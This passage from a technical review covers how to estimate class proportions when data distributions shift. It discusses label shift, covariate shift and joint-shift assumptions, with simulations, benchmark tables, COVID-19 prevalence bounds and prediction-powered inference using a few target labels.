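In *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift*, Choi (2026) works out which tilts can be identified in a simulation with two features, U and V. The outcome is numeric, and its sign can serve as the class. In the source, 22% of outcomes are positive. The log odds of a positive outcome are −2 + 3v, so they depend on V but not on U.

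Let z be 1 for positive outcomes and −1 for negative ones. Choi first considers tilts of the form

exp[a · u + (b + c · u) · z]

and proves that the target's features determine a, b and c. This agrees with the theorem on sparse joint shift. The tilt depends only on U and the class, so label shift holds among cases with the same U, and V still carries information about the class within each of these groups.

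The situation is different if the change in the odds depends on V:

exp[a · u + (b + c · v) · z].

The tilts with a = 1, b = 1.2, c = 0 and with a = 1, b = 0.8, c = −3 produce exactly the same distribution of U and V. The first changes the log odds of a positive outcome to 0.4 + 3v, and the second to −0.4 − 3v. The two probabilities of a positive outcome sum to 1 for every case, so the overall share of positive outcomes is 75% under one tilt and 25% under the other. The first tilt is also the only solution in the identifiable family, because that family leaves out the interaction between V and the class. Choi points out that a good match to the features can't justify leaving it out.

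Choi uses the tilts for *conformal prediction*, which gives each case a set of possible outcomes meant to contain the true one with a chosen probability, here 90%. One method uses the estimated tilt only to weight the labelled cases that determine how large the sets must be. The other also uses it to adjust the model's predictions. The table shows how often the sets contained the true outcome when 75% of target outcomes were positive and V was more or less informative about the sign:

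| Information in V about the sign | Weights only | Weights and adjusted predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90.4% | 89.9% |
| Moderate | 90.4% | 87.8% |
| Weak | 81.9% | 73.0% |
| None | 72.7% | 49.3% |

With the true weights, both methods stayed close to 90% throughout. With strong information, adjusting the predictions also made the sets about 30% shorter. The share of positive outcomes is identifiable in every row except the last, but the fitted tilt had the wrong sign in 8 of the 30 runs with weak information, wrongly indicating that positive outcomes had become rarer when their share had risen from 22% to 75%.

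The weak information was still usable. A two-stage method first estimated the change in U, then applied a version of adjusted count to the signs. Its average error in the weights, defined as half the mean absolute difference from the true weights, was 0.08, compared with 0.32 for the fitted tilt. Both methods failed when V contained no information.

Similar problems appeared in a three-class simulation, where adjusting the predictions lowered the success rate from 92.4% to 81.4%. They also appeared in real data from gas sensors whose readings drift over time, where the success rate for one batch fell from 91% to 74%.

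### Classes that move or stretch

In 2013, Zhang, Schölkopf and colleagues proposed *location-scale shift*, in which the distribution of each class's features may move and stretch but otherwise keeps its shape. This assumption suits errors in measuring instruments, such as a thermometer that reads 0.3 degrees too high.

The class shares are unique if no combination of moved and stretched copies of one class's distribution equals a combination of such copies of another's. Bell curves fail this condition, because moving and stretching can turn any bell curve into any other. If the same instrument measures everyone, it helps to make the stronger assumption that all classes move by the same amount. Suppose the healthy are centred on 0 and the ill on 2 in the source, and the target has equally wide curves centred on 1 and 3. Both classes must then have moved by 1, so the curve centred on 3 belongs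 to the ill.

Unlabelled data can refute the assumption. For example, two classes with one peak each can't produce a target distribution with three peaks. But the data can't confirm the assumption, because two groups of people may have distributions of the expected shapes without being the ill and the healthy.

### Label shift in a learned representation

Label shift may hold for a summary of the features even when it fails for the features. In photographs of birds, for example, the backgrounds may change while the birds look the same. In 2020, Tachet des Combes and colleagues introduced *generalised label shift*, the assumption that a *representation* (a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the features) keeps its distribution within each class. If these within-class distributions are linearly independent, the representation's overall distribution determines the class shares,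 as the features' distribution does under ordinary label shift.

Such a representation is hard to find without target labels. A common approach trains the network until the representation has a similar distribution in the source and target, but this fails when the class shares differ. Suppose 20% of the source and 50% of the target are ill. If the representation separates the classes perfectly in the source and has the same overall distribution in both populations, only 20% of the target can lie in the region for ill people. At least 30% of the target population must then be ill people in the region for healthy people. Avoiding this requires reweighting the source classes first, which requires an estimate of the target's class shares.

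Tachet des Combes and colleagues show that matching the reweighted distributions is enough if each class occupies its own region in both populations. Maity and colleagues call this a strong assumption because it implies that a perfect classifier exists. If the regions were known, one could also find the class shares by counting the people in each region.

Researchers can test whether the target is a mixture of the source classes in any given representation. The test is less informative if the network was trained to make the target fit such a mixture, because the network may have discarded the features that would have revealed a mismatch.

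### Several labelled source populations

With labelled data from several populations, one can assume that each class in the target is a mixture of the same class in the sources. The mixture proportions may differ between classes. Suppose one hospital treats severe cases, of which a test detects 90%, and another treats mild cases, of which it detects 60%. The false positive rate is 10% at both. When 45% of a district test positive, the share of ill people is 44% if all cases are severe, 70% if all are mild, and anywhere in between if they are mixed. A yes/no test can't narrow this range. A test with three possible results can determine the share if the distributions of its results for severe cases, mild cases and healthy people are linearly independent.

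With labels from several sources, researchers can test invariance directly. They can treat each source in turn as the target, hide its labels, and compare the estimated class shares with the true ones. They can also look for groups in which each class has the same distribution of features in every source, to help choose a grouping for sparse joint shift. This doesn't establish that the same groups will work in the district. If both hospitals admit only people with symptoms, test results among ill patients may be the same at both hospitals but different in a district where many ill people have no symptoms.

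## How large the errors are when the assumption is wrong

Researchers who know the target's labels can hide them, estimate the class shares and measure the error. In a simulation, they can also choose the kind of shift. In his 2017 paper, Tasche simulated one source and three kinds of target, and compared adjusted count, the EM algorithm and CDE-Iterate, which repeatedly adjusts a classifier's threshold.

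Half of the source belongs to the positive class. A single feature follows a bell curve in each class, with equal widths and centres two standard deviations apart. Under label shift, the target keeps both curves. Under invariant density ratios, the curves change but the ratio between them stays the same at every feature value. In the remaining target, Tasche replaced this ratio with its square root, so a value that is four times as common among positives as among negatives in the source is only twice as common in the target. With infinitely large samples, the methods would give these estimates:

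| Target | True share | Adjusted count | EM | CDE-Iterate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 10% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| Label shift | 30% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 23.9% |
| Label shift | 90% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 98.8% |
| Invariant density ratios | 10% | 9.6% | 10.0% | 2.6% |
| Invariant density ratios | 30% | 29.1% | 30.0% | 21.7% |
| Invariant density ratios | 90% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 100.0% |
| Square root of the ratio | 10% | 21.9% | 20.2% | 9.1% |
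| Square root of the ratio | 30% | 35.5% | 35.0% | 28.9% |
| Square root of the ratio | 90% | 76.2% | 78.8% | 90.2% |

EM recovers the true share under both label shift and invariant density ratios. Adjusted count recovers it only under label shift, but is never off by more than 2.6 points with invariant density ratios. With the square root, both methods' estimates are about twice the true share when 10% are positive. This change makes the two classes more alike, which lowers the classifier's true positive rate from 84% to 73% and raises its false positive rate from 16% to 26%. Sampling error is much smaller. When Tasche drew 10,000 cases from each population under label shift, EM was never off by more than 0.4 points.

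CDE-Iterate fails under label shift but comes closest to the truth with the square root, because two errors happen to roughly cancel. The method exaggerates any departure from an even split, while the growing similarity of the classes pulls the estimates back towards an even split. Stopping CDE-Iterate after its second round also happens to work quite well under label shift, giving 11.3% for a true share of 10%. Tasche suggests that such accidents could explain the method's good results in earlier experiments.

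### Reviews of books and electronics

González and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on Amazon reviews of books and electronics, counting four or five stars as positive and one or two as negative. Each method had 5,000 labelled reviews and estimated the share of positive reviews in samples of 500. All the methods used logistic regression as the classifier.

The table shows the average absolute error in percentage points when half of the source reviews are positive. In the first column of results, the source and target contain the same mix of products. In the others, all the source reviews are about electronics and all the target reviews are about books.

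| Method | Same mix, 75% positive | Books, 25% positive | Books, 50% positive | Books, 75% positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify and count | 6.8 | 2.9 | 10.7 | 23.1 |
| Adjusted count | 1.9 | 6.9 | 14.7 | 22.5 |
| Posterior averaging | 9.8 | 8.5 | 6.5 | 21.3 |
| EM | 1.5 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 23.6 |

EM is the most accurate of these methods when only the class shares change, but the least accurate in all three columns for books. The pattern suggests that a classifier trained on electronics finds too few positive book reviews. Classify and count does well at 25% because the missed positives offset its usual overestimate of such a low share.

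Errors were far smaller when the source included both kinds of product. When the proportion of books changed by 50 percentage points and the positive share stayed at 50%, EM was off by about 3 points rather than 20. Even a modest number of labelled book reviews evidently helps a lot.

The experiment by González and colleagues can't really establish their conclusion that posterior averaging is the best choice under covariate shift only if the class shares hardly change. Posterior averaging has a clear lead only in the column where 50% of the book reviews are positive. The source share is also 50%, so reporting that share would have given no error. In the other two columns for books, covariate shift doesn't hold. To get 25% positive reviews, they drew fewer positive reviews and more negative ones, which cuts the odds that a review with given words is positive to a third of what they would otherwise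 be. None of the columns covers a case where the class shares change because the features do, which is where posterior averaging should be most useful.

Another experiment varied only the number of positive book reviews, which also changed the composition of the positive class. All the methods that correct for classification errors did worse than under label shift. Classify-and-count and posterior averaging did better, again by accident. When positive reviews were rare, most of them were about electronics. The classifier had seen fewer positive electronics reviews and missed more of them, which offset its usual overcount.

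Finally, González and colleagues changed the meaning of "positive" between source and target. They started with equal numbers of reviews at each of the five ratings. If "positive" means above one star in the source but only five stars in the target, the share of positives is 80% in the source and 20% in the target. The reviews have the same distribution in both, so a method that works perfectly without shift will still estimate 80% for the target. This 60-point error can't be detected from the unlabelled reviews.

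### Test sets that satisfy label shift by construction

Most experiments on estimating class shares create their target samples by resampling within classes. Researchers take a pool of labelled cases, choose a positive share such as 30%, draw positives and negatives at random in that proportion, and repeat this for many other shares. Forman's 2005 experiments used this procedure, now known as the *artificial prevalence protocol*.

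If the source and test samples are drawn at random from the same pool of positives and negatives, each class has the same feature distribution in both, apart from chance, so label shift holds by construction. Tests built this way can show how well a method works with small samples, a poor classifier or extreme class shares, but not what happens when the feature distribution within a class changes. They also favour methods that assume it doesn't change.

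The protocol measures the severity of a shift only by how much the class shares change. *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021), for instance, separates minor from major shifts this way in its multi-class experiments. A method that is robust to these "major" shifts may still fail when the shares stay the same and the distribution of features within one class changes slightly.

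Recent work still relies on this kind of test. Tessa and colleagues evaluated their models of Reddit users on 1,000 resampled sets of 500 users each. The motivating example in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch, 2025) is a fast-evolving virus that becomes resistant to an antibody treatment. The aim is to estimate the share of resistant viruses from their genetic sequences, with an interval that reflects the uncertainty. The method assumes that the distribution of a classifier's scores stays the same among resistant viruses and among non-resistant ones. Igiraneza and colleagues tested it on HIV by resampling two collections of 798 and 937 sequences, and they took the labelled data from the same collections. But in a real epidemic, resistance might spread through new mutations that were absent from the classifier's training data. The resampled sets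 contain no such mutations, so the tests provide little evidence about whether the intervals would be wide enough in the situation that motivated the method.

The LeQua competition, which compares methods on common data, tried to go further in 2024. *An Overview of LeQua 2024, the 2nd International Data Challenge* (Esuli, Moreo and colleagues, 2024) describes four tasks based on Amazon reviews. One is a standard two-class test under label shift. Another, labelled "covariate shift", uses a source with 90% book reviews and 10% electronics reviews, and targets with varying proportions of each. In a third, methods estimate the share of each star rating, from one to five, among reviews of a single product, and the samples are not resampled to chosen class shares.

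| Method | Two classes, label shift | Two classes, "covariate shift" | Five ratings, one product at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 2.1 | 2.0 | 11.1 |
| Adjusted count | 2.6 | 3.1 | 11.9 |
| KDEy | 2.0 | 2.4 | 6.9 |
| Classify and count | 8.0 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| Posterior averaging | 10.2 | 10.7 | 6.7 |

The figures for two classes are average absolute errors in percentage points. The figures for five ratings measure how much of the estimated distribution would have to move along the star scale to match the true one, and how far, as a percentage of the maximum.

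The first two columns of results are nearly the same, but this doesn't mean that EM is robust to covariate shift. The organisers also varied the positive share by resampling, keeping it equal for books and electronics within each sample. Label shift therefore still holds within each product category, while the probability that a given text is positive changes. Esuli and colleagues add that the numerical representation of the texts mainly captured sentiment and may have hidden the difference between products.

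Estimation with two classes has been called almost a "solved problem". That is fair for label shift with 5,000 labelled reviews, but the competition had no two-class task in which the distribution of features within each class changed much.

### Changes that researchers did not create

In the five-rating task, posterior averaging moves from last place in the table to first, and EM and adjusted count fall to the bottom. Esuli and colleagues attribute this to smaller changes in the class shares, which suit a method whose estimates stay close to the source shares. The label shift assumption is also doubtful here, since one-star reviews of a kettle and of a novel contain different complaints. With five similar classes, any correction also magnifies errors more than with two. The results don't separate these explanations, but they show that a ranking from resampled data can reverse on natural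 data.

Card and Smith (2018), in *The Importance of Calibration for Estimating Proportions from Annotations*, found something similar when they trained on earlier documents and estimated class shares in later ones. They expected the label shift assumption to suit labels that exist before the text is written, and the covariate shift assumption to suit labels that people assign after reading it.

Two of their data sets had labels of this second kind. Annotators had marked news articles for themes such as economics or morality, and readers had rated Amazon reviews as helpful or not. The other two had labels that existed before the text. These were the city of a Yelp review and the sentiment of a tweet, as shown by an emoticon that the researchers removed. The researchers tried each method with 500 labelled documents, and again with 2,000 for the news articles and 4,000 for the other data sets.

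Posterior averaging with a model chosen for its calibration on held-out source data was the most accurate method on average for the news articles and the helpfulness ratings. Adjusted count did worse there than classify and count. For cities and tweets, no method was significantly better than all the others. On every data set, classify and count was worse on average than ignoring the new documents and reporting the source share.

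The class shares changed little over time in the Yelp and Twitter data, so a method could do well there by estimating shares close to the source share. To see whether this mattered, Card and Smith resampled one day of tweets to create very different proportions of positive ones. Adjusted count then became far more accurate than posterior averaging, but only when the change was large. They doubt that such artificial changes are a good substitute for real ones. But with natural data, researchers can't control how the class shares change. If adjusted count does badly with 500 labels, the assumption may be false, or the error rates may just be poorly estimated.

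### Deaths in hospitals and at home

With verbal autopsies, the labelled data often come from hospital deaths, where doctors could establish the cause, while the target is all deaths in a community. King and Lu's 2008 method takes the distribution of symptoms for each cause from the hospital data and finds the mixture of causes that reproduces the symptoms reported in the community. It assumes that relatives report the same symptoms for a given cause wherever the person died.

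There are good reasons to doubt that relatives describe the same cause of death alike in hospital and in the community. People who reach a hospital may have had a longer or more severe illness, and their relatives may have heard the diagnosis, which could influence what they remember. Suppose an algorithm assigns pneumonia to 70% of children who died of it in hospital and to 20% of those who died there of something else. In the community, relatives give vaguer accounts, and 30% of pneumonia deaths sound just like deaths from other causes. The algorithm then assigns pneumonia to only 55% of pneumonia deaths. If pneumonia really causes 30% of community deaths, correcting with the hospital rates gives an estimate of 21%, which misses nearly a third of the pneumonia deaths.

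Asking about more symptoms wouldn't reveal this error if the vaguer accounts match those for other causes in every respect. Only independent evidence about the cause of death, such as Pramanik and colleagues' tissue samples, could reveal it. To check whether the algorithm's error rates in hospital deaths also hold in the community, some samples must come from people who died at home, so that the two groups can be compared. Even then, families who agree to sampling may differ from those who refuse. If all the samples came from hospitals, agreement between several hospitals would be weaker evidence, because their patients could all differ in the same way from people who died at home.

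### Machine-written text

Studies that estimate the share of machine-written text usually compare it with older human texts and with samples they produce by prompting a model. For a single telltale word, the estimate is

estimated share = (q − h) / (m − h),

where q is the proportion of papers that contain the word, and h and m are the corresponding proportions for human and machine writing.

Both h and m can change. Suppose that at the start of a study, the word appears in 2% of human papers and 12% of machine-written ones. Later, newer models use it less, or authors learn to delete it, and m falls to 7%. Meanwhile, some people pick up the word from what they read, and h rises to 3%. If half of all papers are now machine-written, 5% contain the word, and the study's estimate is (5 − 2)/(12 − 2), or 30%. The fall in m lowers the estimate by 25 points, and the rise in h raises it by 5.

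The estimates for computer science abstracts were 35% and 18%, so at least one of them must be wrong by more than 8 points. A different choice of prompts and models could easily cause such a gap, because halving the difference between m and h in the formula doubles the estimate.

Mixing human and machine texts in known proportions to see whether the method recovers those proportions is again resampling within classes. If the machine texts come from the same prompts as the training data, the method will pass this test however much those texts differ from the machine texts that authors publish.

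Applying the method to papers from before language models is more informative, because the true share is zero and any other estimate shows that h is wrong. This test can't detect later changes in h, and it doesn't test m. Different sets of telltale words should also give the same estimate, and if they don't, at least one set has changed. The most direct evidence about m would come from recent papers whose authors say how they used a language model, though authors who disclose this may use it differently from those who don't.

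## Using bounds or a few target labels instead

The ministry may be willing to assume that the test's error rates in the district are close to those in the source, but not that they are identical. With *partial identification*, an approach associated with the economist Charles Manski, researchers can use weaker assumptions like this to report a range, which includes every class share compatible with the data and the assumptions they are prepared to defend. With no assumptions the range is 0 to 100%, and each added assumption either narrows it or leaves it unchanged. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, call it "misguided" to report a single number that depends on poorly justified assumptions.

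### Two ranges for the screening example

Label shift fixes the test's true positive rate at 0.80 and its false positive rate at 0.10. Suppose that the ministry assumes only that the true positive rate t lies between 0.70 and 0.90 in the district, and the false positive rate f between 0.05 and 0.15. The share of ill people is still

s = (0.45 − f) / (t − f),

which falls when either rate rises. The lowest possible share is therefore (0.45 − 0.15)/(0.90 − 0.15), or 40%, and the highest is (0.45 − 0.05)/(0.70 − 0.05), or 62%. Every share in between is possible too, because t and f can vary continuously.

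Covariate shift can be relaxed in the same way. In the source, the odds of illness are 2:1 after a positive result and 1:18 after a negative one. If each of these may change by a factor of at most 2, the lowest share comes from odds of 1:1 and 1:36, and the highest from 4:1 and 1:9:

0.45 · 1/2 + 0.55 · 1/37 ≈ 0.24

0.45 · 4/5 + 0.55 · 1/10 ≈ 0.42.

| Largest change allowed in the odds | Lowest share | Highest share |
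|---|---|---|
| None (covariate shift) | 33% | 33% |
| Factor of 2 | 24% | 42% |
| Factor of 3 | 19% | 46% |
| Factor of 4 | 16% | 50% |

The odds have to change by a factor of 4 before the range reaches 50%, the answer under label shift. The range of 40% to 62% excludes 33%, the answer under covariate shift, because a share of 33% would require a false positive rate of 22%, which is above the limit. So the ministry still has to decide which assumption to relax, but some conclusions hold whichever one it relaxes. Illness is more common in the district than in the source, where the share is 20%, if the error rates stay within their limits or if the odds change by a factor of no more than 2.7.

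If a ministry accepted both the limits on the error rates and the factor of 2, only 40% would remain possible, even though the two ranges overlap from 40% to 42%. Odds of at most 4:1 after a positive result mean that at least a fifth of the positives, or 9% of the population, are healthy. Since at most 15% of healthy people test positive, at least 60% of the population must be healthy, which rules out anything above 40%. The answer is this precise only because the two assumptions are barely compatible, so its precision is no reason for confidence. Raising the limit on the false positive rate from 0.15 to 0.20 would widen the range to between 36% and 42%.

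### Infection rates early in the pandemic

Manski and Molinari applied this approach in April 2020, when few people had had a COVID-19 test and most of those had symptoms. Their data divide a population into people who tested positive, people who tested negative and people without a test. They assume that

- everyone who tests positive is infected,
- between 10% and 40% of those who test negative are infected, and
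- people without a test are no more likely to be infected than people with one.

By April 6, 1.7% of New York's population had taken a test, and 40.8% of them were positive. The infection rate among tested people could be as high as 0.408 + 0.40 · 0.592, or 64.5%, and under the third assumption this is also the upper limit for the whole state. If nobody outside the tested group was infected, the statewide rate could be as low as 0.017 · (0.408 + 0.10 · 0.592), or 0.8%. Without the third assumption, the range would be more than 98 percentage points wide.

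*Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (Stoye, 2020) agrees with the general approach but objects to the assumption about negative results. If up to 40% of people with negative results may be infected, the upper limit on prevalence can't fall below 40%, even if every test is negative. If 10% of tests are positive, the assumption also implies that the tests detect only 22% to 53% of infections, which Stoye considers implausibly low. He instead assumes a true positive rate between 70% and 95%, based on the medical literature. In the terms used for the screening example, Manski and Molinari put limits on a posterior, while Stoye puts them on a class-conditional distribution.

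Stoye also restricts how selective testing was. He assumes that the odds of having had a test are at least κ times as high for infected people as for others. Equivalently, the odds of infection are at least κ times as high among people with a test as among people without one. Setting κ to 1 gives Manski and Molinari's third assumption. These are the resulting ranges for the infection rate on April 6:

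| | Manski and Molinari | Stoye, κ at least 1 | Stoye, κ at least 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 0.1–51.7% | 0.1–27.9% | 0.1–16.2% |
| New York | 0.8–64.5% | 0.7–58.3% | 0.7–41.4% |
| Italy | 0.3–51.0% | 0.2–26.3% | 0.2–15.3% |

The lower limits hardly differ, because all three sets of assumptions allow for the possibility that every infected person has been tested. Ruling that out requires a cap on κ, but a high cap raises the lower limit only slightly. For Italy on April 24, a cap of 100 raises it from 0.34% to 0.47%.

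Ranges this wide can still answer some questions. In Italy, 12.5% of people with a confirmed infection had died by April 6, but Manski and Molinari showed that the rate among all infected people was at most 8.6%. Stoye's assumptions with κ of at least 1 imply that at least 0.26% of infected Italians had died by April 24, which contradicted speculation that COVID-19 was no deadlier than flu. Under Manski and Molinari's assumptions, the rate could have been 0.10%, which is close to that of flu.

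### What a confidence interval leaves out

Manski and Molinari give no margins of error, since their data are complete counts of tests rather than samples. Stoye estimates that allowing for chance would change his bounds by no more than the rounding in his tables. Most of the uncertainty comes from what we can't learn from the tests, and a conventional confidence interval leaves this out.

If 100,000 people in the district took the screening test and 45% were positive, adjusted count would give 50% with a margin of error of 0.4 points, treating the source rates as exact. But if the false positive rate had risen from 10% to 11%, the estimate would be off by 0.7 points. In that case, a larger sample would make the interval less likely to contain the true share.

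To include both kinds of uncertainty, one can calculate the range at each end of the confidence interval for the proportion of positives. With 1,000 people tested, that interval is 41.9% to 48.1%, and the limits on the error rates give 36% to 66% for the share of ill people. With 100,000 people, the range shrinks to just over 40% to 62%, and more tests can't narrow it further.

Research on intervals for class shares has mostly accounted only for sampling error. *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift* (Tasche, 2019) compared eleven methods in simulations. Maximum likelihood and a version of adjusted count that uses predicted probabilities gave the shortest reliable intervals, and more accurate classifiers made intervals shorter. Tasche notes the restriction that every simulated target satisfied label shift exactly, so 90% coverage in the study means 90% coverage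 if label shift holds. The same condition applies to the method of Igiraneza and colleagues, whose intervals also account for sampling error in the labelled data.

### Labelling a random sample of the target

Manski and Molinari conclude that better data would be preferable to stronger assumptions, and urge random testing. The ministry could likewise choose 400 people in the district at random and have doctors establish who is ill. If half of them are, the margin of error is

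1.96 · √(0.50 · 0.50 / 400) ≈ 0.049,

or about 5 percentage points. This requires correct diagnoses and a random sample, but no assumption about how the district differs from the source. It works equally well in the district with the harmless infection and the one with the new strain. Even 80 diagnoses would give a margin of 11 points, which makes the interval about as wide as the range from 40% to 62%.

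The screening test can make these diagnoses go further. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general method for combining a few labels with many predictions. For a class share, it amounts to

estimate = share of the target predicted positive + (share of the labelled cases in the class − share of the labelled cases predicted positive).

Suppose 45% of the district test positive. Among the people with a diagnosis, 50% are ill and 45% test positive, so the estimate is 45% + (50% − 45%) = 50%. If the people with a diagnosis are a random sample of the district, the term in brackets equals, on average, the difference between the share of ill people and the share of positives in the whole district. Adding it therefore removes the bias of classify and count, whatever the test's error rates.

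With n labelled and N unlabelled cases, the margin of error is

1.96 · √(variance of (prediction − label) / n + variance of the predictions / N).

In the screening example with 50% ill, the test misses illness in 10% of the population and wrongly flags another 5%. The variance of the difference between prediction and label is 0.1475, compared with 0.25 for the label alone. With 100,000 test results, 400 diagnoses give a margin of 3.8 points instead of 4.9, and about 240 diagnoses with the test would be as good as 400 without it. With only 1,000 test results, the second term cancels the gain and the margin is again 4.9 points.

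Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that survey statisticians have long known this formula as the *difference estimator*. They tested it on labelled data by keeping a random sample of the labels and hiding the rest. To show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 labelled images with an image classifier's predictions and 449 without them. To show that part of the Amazon rainforest had disappeared, they needed 21 labelled plots with predictions and 35 without. In both cases, the interval based on predictions alone missed the true value. These experiments show how much predictions can help when the labelled cases are a random sample, but not what happens otherwise.

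Bad predictions don't bias the estimate, but they can make it less precise. In the district with the harmless infection, the test wrongly flags 36% of the population. The estimate is still centred on the true share of 9%, but its margin is 4.7 points, compared with 2.8 for the 400 diagnoses alone. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026), when only a small fraction of cases have labels, predictions make the estimate more precise if and only if their variance is less than twice their covariance with the labels.

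A refinement multiplies every prediction by a number λ. Setting λ to 0 ignores the predictions, and setting it to 1 gives the original formula. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ and, with a suitable λ, at least as precise as using the labels alone. In the screening example with 100,000 test results, the best λ is about 0.7 and gives a margin of 3.5 points. With the harmless infection, the best λ is 0.2 and the margin is 2.6 points. Choosing λ from the data works less well with very few labels. Song and colleagues cite a result for normally distributed data, where predictions help only if their correlation with the labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), with n the number of labels. This threshold is 0.05 for 400 labels and 0.24 for 20.

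Researchers must also train the classifier on data other than the labeled cases they use for the correction. Otherwise, its errors on those cases will be unusually small, and the interval will be too narrow. A classifier trained on source data avoids this problem.

### When the labelled cases are not a random sample

People with a diagnosis often differ from people without one. Suppose again that half the district is ill and the test has its usual error rates, but that ill people are twice as likely as healthy people to get a diagnosis. Two thirds of those with a diagnosis will then be ill. Alternatively, doctors might examine people who test positive twice as often as people who test negative. The table shows what four methods would estimate from very large samples, when the true share is 50%:

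| Method | Random sample | Ill people twice as likely to get a diagnosis | Positives twice as likely to get a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ill people among those with a diagnosis | 50% | 67% | 62% |
| Prediction-powered estimate (λ = 1) | 50% | 55% | 45% |
| Posteriors from the diagnosed people, averaged over the district | 50% | 59% | 50% |
| Adjusted count with error rates from the diagnosed people | 50% | 50% | 38% |

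If the people with a diagnosis are a random sample of the district, every method works. Otherwise, we again have to choose between assuming label shift and assuming covariate shift, this time between the people in the district who have a diagnosis and those who don't. Adjusted count works if getting a diagnosis depends only on whether someone is ill, and averaging posteriors works if it depends only on the test result. If it depends on both, all four methods can fail.

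Fiksel, Datta and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Bayes Quantification Learning under Dataset Shift*, take the approach in the last row of the table. They estimate a classifier's error rates from a small labelled sample of the target, and the sample's class proportions need not match the target's. Their method also accepts uncertain labels, such as a doctor's judgement that a death was 70% likely to be from pneumonia. They apply it to verbal autopsies and argue that a given cause of death probably produces similar symptoms in hospital and in the community. King and Lu made the same doubtful assumption, and labels from the right country or district don't make it safer if they all come from hospital patients.

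Researchers who choose the sample themselves can avoid the problem even if they don't choose everyone with equal probability. For example, the ministry could examine positives twice as often and give each of them half the weight. This works as long as the ministry knows everyone's probability of selection and none is zero. But if people's decision to come forward depends on whether they are ill, even after accounting for everything on record, all the methods that Song and colleagues review are biased without further assumptions, including simply counting the labels.

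### Questions that need more labels

Estimating a class share takes relatively few target labels. In a July 2026 study, Han and colleagues consider a more demanding task, in which classifiers return a set of plausible labels for each case and the set should include the true label at least 90% of the time in every class. Each label gets a score, which is lower for more plausible labels, and enters the set if that score is below the threshold for its class. The ideal threshold is the 90th percentile of the scores among the target members of the class. It therefore depends on how features are distributed within the class, while a class share measures only the size of the class.

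Han and colleagues prove that labelled source data and unlimited unlabelled target data don't generally determine these thresholds. They divide some of the target's features into two regions, A and B, where the scores for one class are higher in A. In one possible target, the class occurs only in B. In another, everyone in A belongs to it as well, so it needs a higher threshold. The feature distributions are identical. Returning every label for every case would be reliable in both targets but useless. Any method without target labels that is reliable in both must therefore include the label for many cases in A, even when none of them belong to the class. This adds at least

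m · (θ − α) / θ

labels to the average set, compared with the smallest reliable sets for the first target. Here m is the share of the target in A, θ is the fraction of the class that lies in A in the second target, and α is the permitted error rate. If 10% of the target lies in A and makes up half the class, and α is 10%, the average set has at least 0.08 unnecessary labels.

Knowing the class shares would not be enough to determine the thresholds. In another of their constructions, both possible targets are split evenly between two classes and differ only in the scores within each class. Under label shift, the distribution of scores within each class does not change, so the source thresholds remain correct whatever the class shares are. The shares still have to be estimated from the target's features.

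To estimate the thresholds for K classes with an error of at most ε in each, one needs on the order of

log K / ε² labels per class, or K · log K / ε² in total,

for a fixed confidence level. Han and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor if it fixes the number of labels per class in advance. Halving the error thus takes four times as many labels. If researchers label target cases at random instead, rare classes add to the cost, because a class that makes up 1% of the target appears only once in every 100 labels on average.

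Their experiments include a model that recognises 60 human activities from recordings of body movements. To guarantee 90% reliability in every class with 95% confidence, their method needs at least 74 labels per class, or 4,440 in total, to set finite thresholds for all 60 classes. Even with 149 labels per class, its sets are 2.3 times as large as those from a simpler method without this guarantee. If the 4,440 labels came from a random sample of the target, the estimated share of a class that makes up one sixtieth of the target would have a margin of error of only 0.4 percentage points.
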